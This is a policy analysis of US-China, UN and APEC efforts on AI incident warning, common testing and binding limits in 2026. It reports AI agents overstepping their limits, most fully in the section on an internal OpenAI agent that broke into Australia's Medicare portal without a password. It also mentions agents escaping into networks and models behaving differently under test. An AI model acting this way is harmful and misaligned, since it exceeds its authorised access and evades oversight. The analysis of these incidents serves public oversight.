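| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | To discuss risks and benefits |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" | A communication mechanism |
| The term "SI" | Both countries agreed to use it | China values Washington's use of it |

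The disagreement over the term probably does little harm, since both governments know what they are discussing, but it could matter if they write down which systems the channel covers. An American official might use "SI" for every kind of AI, as Trump does, while an engineer would normally understand "superintelligence" as a system far more capable than any human. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would not count under the engineer's definition.

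The two governments' accounts agree much more closely on AI than they did after Woodside in 2023, when the Chinese readout did not mention risk. But the White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue and had only "agreed to establish" the channel, which means the channel was still a plan when the dialogue already existed, at least on paper.

Trump also set limits on the dialogue before Xi was back in Beijing. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. One country could warn the other that an AI agent had escaped without revealing how a company built it, but the other side's engineers would probably ask how it got out, and the answer could include details Trump did not want to share.

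### What the governments left open

Neither government has said publicly which incidents would prompt it to send a warning, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* the morning after the announcement. Experts interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the US government broadcaster VOA, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

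Triolo's threshold would produce far more messages than Chan's. The governments might hear of a fault before anyone was hurt, but they might also start to ignore the channel if most of the messages were trivial. Chan's threshold would reserve the channel for emergencies, when some of the damage would already be done. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks. The distinction matters because a government would obviously want to report an accident that might look like an attack, but conceal a real attack.

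The White House did not name an agency to run the channel. Triolo thought it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson added that a warning involving nuclear command systems should reach the presidents quickly. The Treasury can negotiate a channel like this, but it is an odd choice for judging urgently, at any hour, whether an AI agent has escaped.

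A government can only pass on what it knows. Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to tell them about serious incidents. He also thought the channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how well the two sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged. Neither government has published any promise about what a warning must contain or how quickly it must arrive.

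Bessent described a larger purpose for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, reported on 11 November. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and he wanted them to share best practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, so it deserves some caution, but Sputnik's account of the channel is consistent with the White House's.

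Testing before release was new, as the White House had offered only an exchange of views in its September text. But exchanging best practices is much less than running common tests. Each side could explain how it checks whether a model helps with hacking without revealing how its own models had scored. Bessent was also describing what he expected, and nobody had yet announced a Chinese commitment to it.

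### The missing November round

The White House had promised the next exchange "by November". Experts told VOA they expected it around the APEC summit and set a low standard for success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was a first conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, suspected that September's limited results were already close to the most the relationship would allow.

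As of early December, there was no public confirmation that the round had taken place, and no venue, head of delegation or result was known. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If officials had held a successful round on AI that month, one of the two governments would probably have wanted to announce it.

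That does not prove the round was missed. Officials may have met quietly, especially if they discussed real incidents. Or the presidents' own meeting may have been the promised exchange, as The Korea Times read the White House's wording in September. Bessent, the American official most involved in the dialogue, sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. But the presidents could hardly have settled what a warning should contain in an hour, with trade, Taiwan and Iran also on the agenda.

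### What was said about AI in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Xi asked for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, whose report closely follows the Chinese account, reported that Trump proposed wider cooperation on farm products, energy and AI.

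China said in its summary of the meeting that both sides had pledged more cooperation on AI and drug control, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not yet released a summary when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* after the summit. The closest American equivalent is an NBC interview in which Trump said that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

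The US president spoke of "guardrails" in the same week that he promised the other APEC leaders to resist efforts to regulate AI. He did not say what the guardrails were or who would set them. They could be domestic rules in each country, which would fit what Kratsios had told the Security Council. The Chinese summary gives no details either. The meeting confirmed that both presidents wanted to keep discussing AI, but it produced no known new details about the channel.

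Beijing did not publicly tie its cooperation on AI safety to chips. Its ministries objected to the new restrictions, but CNA found no mention of AI chips in the Chinese summary of the presidents' meeting. At the AI talks in Geneva two years earlier, the Chinese delegation had protested American restrictions. Keeping chips separate from AI safety would remove one cause of failure, but the separation may not last. The Treasury, which is leading the dialogue for Washington, also helped draft the new restrictions, and China's commerce ministry had threatened to retaliate.

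Trump and Xi then met with Vladimir Putin for about 90 minutes. Their four-point declaration covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks. The Romanian text printed in Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026) does not mention AI.

The omission is most noticeable in the passage on nuclear weapons. The presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on nuclear risks without setting a date. They could have added the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that Xi and Joe Biden had affirmed in Lima in 2024, which would have brought Russia into that agreement. The wording already existed, and adding it would have required little of them. It is not known why they left it out. Trump may not have wanted to repeat an agreement made by Biden,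 or nobody may have proposed it.

The three presidents promised to reform the UN so that it better serves its basic mission of peace and security. Washington has argued that the UN's work on AI distracts from that mission, while Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, so each could agree to the promise with a different reform in mind.

### Why Washington accepts from Beijing what it rejects at the UN

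American officials objected in February that authoritarian governments might influence the UN's work on AI. That objection cannot explain why the United States treats the UN's work differently from its dialogue with China, because China has at most two of the 40 seats on the UN's Scientific Panel but is one of only two parties to the dialogue.

A better explanation is that the United States has more control over a dialogue with China than over the UN. Other governments can outvote it in the General Assembly, but nothing happens in the dialogue without American consent. The dialogue has no secretariat to propose a next step, and the president can end the talks whenever he likes. Trump also gets the credit for a deal he makes himself, while he would have to share credit for a UN resolution with 192 other member states.

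A second reason is that China has more to offer. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory got loose in American networks, Beijing would be far more likely than most UN members to know something about it. Washington would be in the same position if an American agent got loose in Chinese networks.

It also helps that Washington has conceded so little. Kratsios told the Council to share best practices, and Bessent expects to do the same with China. Neither proposed a limit on what companies may build or a right to inspect their laboratories. The incident channel is the one real addition, and a government can send a warning without giving up any control over its companies. By the same reasoning, the United States could accept the UN system of incident notices that Altman and Amodei had asked for, so its refusal seems to have more to do with the UN than with sharing the notices.

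The US-China arrangement disadvantages countries outside it. While the Council was meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed non-public files. He would not have learned of the breach through a channel between Washington and Beijing. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had warned the Council that developing countries must not become "mere users" of technologies designed elsewhere. Two days later, the United States and China, which build most of those technologies, agreed on a channel between themselves.

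China can use both routes, treating the United States as an equal partner in one forum and criticizing American dominance in the other. At a later Council debate on technology and the settlement of disputes, Fu again called for the UN to be the main channel, the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reported.

### Did the UN or APEC shape the bilateral agreement?

The Security Council meeting probably did not prompt the US-China incident channel. Bessent had been working on the channel the weekend before the Council met, though the two countries announced it two days after four speakers asked the Council for better reporting of AI incidents. The summer's breaches are a more likely source of both the speakers' requests and the channel, since Delangue described one of the breaches to the Council and Bessent had named runaway agents among the risks he discussed with the Chinese.

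There is little sign of the UN's earlier work either. In Lima, Biden and Xi had both mentioned their governments' General Assembly resolutions on AI. The White House's September 2026 passage on AI does not mention those resolutions, the Scientific Panel or the panel's July report, which warned about disobedient agents. American negotiators may still have read the report, and a Chinese diplomat could have used its findings in private. But the administration had voted against the panel's members and was unlikely to cite them.

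APEC mainly affected the timing of the US-China dialogue, because its summit brought Trump to China in the month set for the next exchange. None of the known bilateral wording comes from the APEC AI Initiative or the two statements from Chengdu. The bilateral talks may instead have influenced APEC, since "SI" had become one of the disputed terms in APEC's negotiations by November.

The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit that Trump was to host near Miami. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

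## Shared evidence, incident reports and common tests

Governments can begin to assess evidence together, warn each other of incidents and develop common tests without a treaty or a promise to limit what their companies build, so the UN and APEC are most likely to help with these tasks. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for incidents, and Washington has talked of exchanging test methods, but as of early December 2026 neither the channel nor the exchange was known to be operating.

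### Three ways to write a scientific assessment

The UN's Scientific Panel drew on the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit in Britain in November 2023. The report's latest edition has more than 100 expert authors, according to Xiao and colleagues. Both the panel and the report differ from the IPCC, the climate body that the G77 wanted to copy.

| | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
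|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair, Yoshua Bengio, and his team | A bureau elected by governments, mostly from governments' nominees |
| Do governments approve the text? | No | No, but their nominees comment on drafts | Yes, they approve the summary line by line |
| Speed | Yearly, with briefs in between | About yearly, with shorter updates | Six or seven years for a full assessment |
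| Right to company data | None | None | None |

At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, governments approving an IPCC summary line by line cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. If an AI report needed the same approval, they might cut a chart of who owns the world's computing power. The delay would also outweigh the benefit of approval, because the models the report covered would be obsolete by the time governments agreed on the wording.

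The lack of company data matters much more for AI than for the climate. Scientists can measure air temperature without data from oil companies, but AI companies hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models. The UN panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, twelve days after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. The panel could not have mentioned the breach, because OpenAI did not discover it until August.

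Bengio helps to lead both AI assessments, and one cites the other, so an official who finds the same warning in both should not count it as two independent findings.

### When one power rejects the sponsor

The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members. It supported the first International AI Safety Report but declined to back the 2026 edition, and in January 2026 it announced that it would leave the IPCC. Its objections evidently go beyond the UN's role in AI.

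American scientists still work on such reports. Two sit on the UN panel, and in 2025 American universities formed an alliance to nominate IPCC authors when their government stopped doing so. A report can therefore include American expertise without the US government's endorsement, which is enough to make it useful in an argument. In an essay asking Washington to cooperate with China on safety, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, cites the International AI Safety Report for the two dangers that worry her most, AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. An American official who disagrees with her can look up the underlying studies and explain why, whatever he thinks of the report's sponsors.

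But a report cannot make a hostile government act, and American negotiators who relied on a UN document would probably weaken their position at home. The two countries' national AI institutes could get around this by each marking which of the panel's findings they accept, dispute or cannot judge. Neither government would have to endorse the UN, and the disputed findings would give their experts something specific to discuss. Unofficial talks have already done some work of this kind. Xiao's centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019 and have compared, among other things, what each side means by common AI terms.

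### Who had to report the Medicare breach?

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released to parliament, reports that the agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password. OpenAI told the magazine that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

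OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and began work on the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but OpenAI had not formally notified the government when they met.

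| Delay | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to its discovery by OpenAI | 53 days | Live monitoring of agents |
| From discovery to the email | 30 days | A legal deadline |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A contact point with staff on duty |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had since learned that a partial warning is better than a late one. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed Australia might never have found the breach without the email. The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, so a duty to report could not have shortened it. OpenAI now monitors its models live during tests. Kwon said this allowed it to tell the state of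 New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae.

None of the four possible channels required a warning to Australia in June, August or September.

In 2024, the UN General Assembly encouraged governments to promote incident reporting, but this put no duty on OpenAI or the US government. The UN also keeps a directory of officials whom governments can contact about serious cyber incidents, which more than 100 states have joined since it opened in May 2024. The US government could have used it to alert Australia in August, but only if OpenAI had told US officials about the breach and they had chosen to pass the news on. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach during the General Assembly. The timing was a coincidence of his travel schedule.

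APEC had no text on AI incidents on the day of the breach, although Australia and the United States are both members. On 23 July its digital ministers agreed to work more closely with companies and technical organizations on data breaches, according to CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI*. This voluntary promise was in place when OpenAI discovered the breach less than three weeks later, but it did not apply to companies, and the ministers had not named anyone to receive reports or set a deadline.

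The United States and Australia are close allies with many ways to exchange secrets, but they are not known to have promised to warn each other about escaped AI agents. The bilateral US-China channel did not exist on any of the three dates, and it would not have included Australia.

Domestic law did not require a report either. Australia prohibits breaking into computers, but that ban does not require anyone to report a break-in. Marles said the case raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law and that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia's reporting duties cover other events, such as serious breaches of personal information and ransomware payments, which victims must report within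 72 hours under the Cyber Security Act, described in Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*. OpenAI's home state, California, passed a law that makes frontier developers report AI incidents involving death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe to state officials within 15 days, but it does not require them to tell a foreign victim. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

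### Australia's answer

On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The recommendation he had accepted was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government had not set the reporting deadline, but it planned to introduce a law in 2027 and to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. That protection is sensible, because a company that expects punishment either way has less reason to report.

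Services Australia's record shows that a deadline does not guarantee speed. Australian organizations have 30 days to assess a suspected breach of personal data. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency reported 165 breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018-19 and 2024-25, 117 of them at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. OpenAI's 30 days was shorter than any of those 117 delays.

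National laws like the one Australia plans could still do more for incident warning than anything the UN or APEC has adopted. Australia can fine OpenAI because OpenAI wants to do business there, but a Chinese laboratory with no Australian customers could ignore the law more easily. No single country would see the whole pattern, because OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations around the world about incidents involving misaligned agents, and each knows mainly about its own. The UN could help by collecting such notices, with the victims' names removed, and passing them to the Scientific Panel.

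### A Chinese agent in an American hospital

Suppose instead that an agent from a Chinese laboratory breaks into an American hospital during training and shuts down its patient records. The staff would notice within minutes but would not know who had done it. American investigators might trace the attack to servers in China and suspect the Chinese state. Xiao warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts, which could make a crisis worse.

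The UN has a voluntary norm that partly fits this case. In 2015 the General Assembly called on states to follow norms for cyberspace that American and Chinese experts had helped write. Under one of them, a state should respond to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity from its territory against another state's critical infrastructure. A hospital would probably count as critical infrastructure, but the norm applies only once the victim has asked for help, and it doesn't cover accidents. APEC has nothing comparable, and the next meeting of its digital officials could be months away.

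Domestic law would cover only part of the problem, because the United States can require the hospital to report the attack but has little power over a laboratory in China. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators only hours to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities. It is unclear whether the rules cover an agent that does all its damage abroad. If they don't, the Chinese government might learn of the accident from the US government.

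The bilateral channel suits this case best. Beijing could tell Washington that an agent had escaped, which internet addresses it was using, how the hospital could block it and whether the laboratory had shut it down. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also claim that it was an accident. The claim would be more believable if the message helped the hospital recover, and even more so if it arrived before the Americans complained. The channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

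The channel would help less if the agent ran on an open Chinese model. Anyone could have downloaded the model, so its developer and the Chinese government might know no more about the attack than the hospital does.

### Nuclear accidents and computer emergencies

Governments have written rules for a similar problem before. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States and China have both joined. It requires a country that has an accident to notify states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and tell them what happened, when and where.

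Much of this could be copied for AI without a treaty, for example through an exchange of letters between Washington and Beijing. The first message is short, so the sender doesn't have to wait for a full investigation the way OpenAI did. A neutral office passes the message on to countries the sender may have poor relations with. The UN could run such an office for AI, as long as it was staffed at all hours and had no power to judge the sender.

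The nuclear rules on what to report are harder to copy. States must report when radioactive material may cross a border and endanger people in another state. AI agents cross borders constantly in ordinary research, so governments would need a threshold based on unauthorized access or damage. AI incidents are also easier to conceal, because radiation eventually exposes a government that stays silent, while Services Australia had noticed nothing in the twelve weeks before OpenAI's email.

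Computer emergency response teams, groups of engineers who warn one another about attacks and software flaws, offer a less formal model. The first began in the United States in 1988, after a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread through the early internet much faster than he had intended. The teams exchange technical facts, such as which flaw an attacker is using and how to fix it, and generally leave it to others to assign blame. After an accidental attack on a hospital, engineers could begin this work while diplomats were still deciding how to describe the incident.

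National teams in the Asia-Pacific formed the APCERT network in 2003 and hold a yearly drill. Teams from both China and Taiwan belong to it, but the American government's team does not. APCERT is not an APEC body, although it has worked with APEC's telecommunications group. APEC's digital ministers could ask the network to rehearse responding to an escaped AI agent at its next drill and to invite the American team. This would require no new duty and no decision on Taiwan's status. However, the teams mostly help the owners of computer networks and have no right to see an AI laboratory's records.

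### How two rivals could run the same test

A test score means little unless the test conditions are known. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking exercise in one attempt out of five. If an American laboratory allows it one attempt, the expected success rate is 20%, but if a Chinese laboratory allows ten attempts and counts any success, the expected rate is about 89%, assuming the attempts are independent. The laboratories would also have to agree on the model's tools, the time limit and whether its safeguards were switched on.

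National AI institutes could settle these conditions in four steps:

1. They choose a danger that both governments fear from third parties, such as criminals using AI to attack hospitals.
2. They write down the conditions of the test.
3. Both run it on the same open model, which either can download, and look for the cause if their scores differ.
4. Each then tests its own country's closed models with new questions of the same kind, and tells the other as much about the results as it chooses.

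The first three steps reveal almost nothing about either country's best models. The fourth reveals more, and it requires the governments to trust each other unless they also agree to inspections.

Several countries' institutes already work together in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024. China was not among the initial members, which MacCarthy and Schonander consider unfortunate. Six of the ten founding members (Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) also belong to APEC. An APEC workshop on testing could therefore bring Chinese experts together with most of the network without requiring the network to admit China.

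Since 1998, APEC members have had a voluntary arrangement for accepting each other's test reports on telecommunications equipment, so that manufacturers need not repeat the same tests in every market. This is a useful precedent for AI, and APEC's working groups could start by agreeing on what a report about an AI model should contain. But some AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, which telephones do not, so governments would have less reason to trust a foreign laboratory's report on a model than one on a telephone.

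International standards bodies are better suited to defining terms and procedures than to writing test questions. The United States and China both take part in the main committee for AI standards, which the International Organization for Standardization runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. A standard typically takes years to write, so it should describe how to design and report a test and leave out the questions, which would be out of date before the committee finished.

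Publishing the questions would make it easier for models to memorize the answers, a problem the Scientific Panel had described. It could also be dangerous, because a test on biological weapons may contain hints that would help someone make such a weapon, and a realistic hacking test may reveal flaws that nobody has fixed. Even the list of subjects is sensitive, because it shows a rival which abilities the testers think a model might soon have.

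American testers can download most of the leading Chinese models, but Chinese testers cannot download the best American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model. In July 2026 the US government was still restricting the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. A plan for each side to test the other's best models would therefore fail at once.

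### Proposals and objections

MacCarthy and Schonander made the most detailed proposal for the bilateral dialogue in July 2026. American and Chinese specialists would regularly exchange testing protocols and methods of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The exchanges would cover a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons and serious failures in critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its safety measures depend on what the other did, and both would leave export controls, access to American models and the future of open models to other talks.

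One objection is that this asks too little. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines may come later, once regular contact has restored some trust. Their reply persuasively describes what the two governments will accept now, but it is weaker if AI advances faster than trust grows, and they set no date or condition for moving on to limits.

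The opposite objection is that even a modest exchange could help a rival. A good test of a model's hacking ability shows how to draw out that ability fully, which an attacker also wants to know. The two sides could reduce this risk by starting with published methods and trying them on open models. The first exchanges would be less valuable, but officials would find out whether they could work together before sharing anything secret.

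Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, proposed a crisis mechanism in which the two governments would also define red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was too much to expect from the next phase of the talks. Two months later, the governments agreed to set up the incident channel without red lines.

Chinese scholars have proposed broader ideas. Xiao wants joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, suggests that the two countries promote ways of classifying AI risks that more countries could accept. Smaller states might reasonably fear that two powers would write the categories and present them to everyone else. Sun denies that he is proposing a "G2" and suggests building on existing UN frameworks. His proposal would better address that fear if other countries helped design the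 categories from the start, which they could do through the Global Dialogue or an APEC working group.

Governments may also suspect that the common tests Chinese diplomats and American AI executives requested at the UN in 2026 would be used for commercial advantage. In September 2025, the American government's AI testing centre reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the commerce secretary used the results to declare that American AI was ahead. Governments can address this suspicion by agreeing on the method before anyone sees a score and having institutes in several countries repeat the test.

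Australia's plan does not depend on agreement between the United States and China. Its AI Safety Institute would independently assess the safety of models, and a new regulator could penalize companies that refused the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers would come from. Australia could share the work with other institutes in the network, so that each country examined a few dangers thoroughly and accepted the others' results on the rest. A harder problem is that a company could keep its newest model out of a small market to avoid the tests. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal was still in internal use at OpenAI, so Australia never had to approve its sale.

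## Binding limits and verification

Governments can share tests and warnings without restricting what their companies build. An enforceable limit needs a definition of what is forbidden, a way to check compliance and consequences for violations. The UN has no such limit for AI, but its members have voted on related questions since 2024, mostly in the General Assembly's First Committee. That committee handles disarmament and sends its drafts to the full Assembly for a final vote.

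### How the two powers voted on military AI

The United States voted in 2024 for the Assembly's first resolution on AI in the military domain, but voted against its successor in 2025. The 2025 text asked governments to keep studying the subject and arranged a three-day meeting for them. It passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) lists the other opponents in committee as Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China, Britain and France did not vote against it.

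In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States objected that the text might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology and over American soldiers. It did not point to any rule in the text that would hamper its armed forces. It also said it would welcome talks on military AI outside the UN.

Such talks took place outside the UN in February 2026, at a summit in La Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed its 20 non-binding principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*. About 60 countries had endorsed the results of each of the two earlier summits, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The United States backed both, while China backed only the first. Since Washington declined to sign even outside the UN, the venue explains only part of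 its resistance. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a prisoner's dilemma in which governments see the need for restrictions but do not want to restrain themselves while their adversaries move ahead.

The UN meeting followed in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. According to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, it was the first UN gathering on military AI, but only an "informal exchange".

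### The vote on nuclear command

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on nuclear weapons, led by Mexico, titled *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. "Demands" is a strong word for the Assembly, but the resolution is only a recommendation.

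The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations reported that Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. China abstained four days after its State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper with a chapter on "leading" security governance in emerging fields.

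A difference in scope may explain the result. The resolution quotes the sentence on human control that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed in Lima a year earlier, along with a similar commitment by Britain and France, but the Assembly demanded more than those governments had promised. The Lima sentence covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, while the resolution covers the whole system that informs the decision and carries it out, including communications. A government that wants AI to sort radar signals could accept the Lima sentence but fear that the resolution would restrict that use.

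Even some supporters thought the text was vague. Switzerland complained that it did not set out what human control means for nuclear weapons, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in order to win over the nuclear powers, which "still elected to turn their back". Reaching Critical Will records that eight countries voted against even the paragraph that put the subject on the next year's agenda.

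The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on enforcing the principle. Other countries have kept raising it. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India, which had abstained, told the First Committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Indian news site ETV Bharat reported that in early December, 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted.

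Governments have also begun to vote against each other on civilian AI. The Assembly adopted both of its 2024 resolutions on the subject without a vote, but on 25 November 2026 its economic committee approved a Russian draft by 79 to 57, over American and European objections. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Vedomosti reports 42. The draft warns against a handful of companies and states monopolizing AI. Some governments may have withheld their support because Russia sponsored it, so the result is a poor measure of support for the UN's role. Even so, a binding text would be much harder to agree on than this one.

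### Trump's plan for the biological weapons ban

On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He proposed that the UN help to verify compliance.

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not set up an inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme. In 2001, after more than six years of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. American officials could make the same arguments against inspecting AI laboratories.

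AI could help by comparing trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and disease reports to pick out suspicious facilities. Someone would still have to visit them to determine what happens inside, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. China would have little reason to accept an accusation based on an American model's output unless Chinese experts could examine the model and the data behind it.

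A month after the speech, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) told the First Committee that AI "will increase confidence in arms control agreements". The Assembly then adopted its resolution on the convention without a vote. As of early December 2026, the convention still had no inspectors, and there was no public sign of a working AI system to do their job.

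In the same session, however, the United States voted against a UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. It said it shared the goal but objected to the cost. The Assembly approved the group by 170 to 2. The biological proposal still matters as a precedent, because it means that the Trump administration does not reject every UN role in checking a ban on a dangerous technology.

### Red lines, pacing and an agency

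In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who later became a co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and deploying systems that can copy themselves without permission. As of December 2026, governments had no such agreement.

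Red lines are attractive because governments can reject an outcome without first agreeing on how AI works. But an engineer cannot comply with a rule such as "never help build a biological weapon" until someone decides which test result means that a model gives too much help. Red lines therefore depend on common tests, which the United States and China did not have.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, shifted attention to the speed of development. Governments could control speed by capping the computing power used to train a single model and raising the cap each year. Inspectors can count computing power more easily than they can measure danger. But the count becomes a worse guide to danger as engineers learn to get the same ability from less computing power, so someone would have to keep adjusting the cap. Both governments could also object to a common pace. Trump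 says that America leads China by at least a year. Beijing could see a common pace as a way to make that lead permanent, while Washington could see it as giving up the chance to extend the lead.

Several proposals would create an agency to enforce such limits, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors count it, seal containers and take samples. If the figures do not match, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed a similar agency that would inspect and test any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict its deployment.

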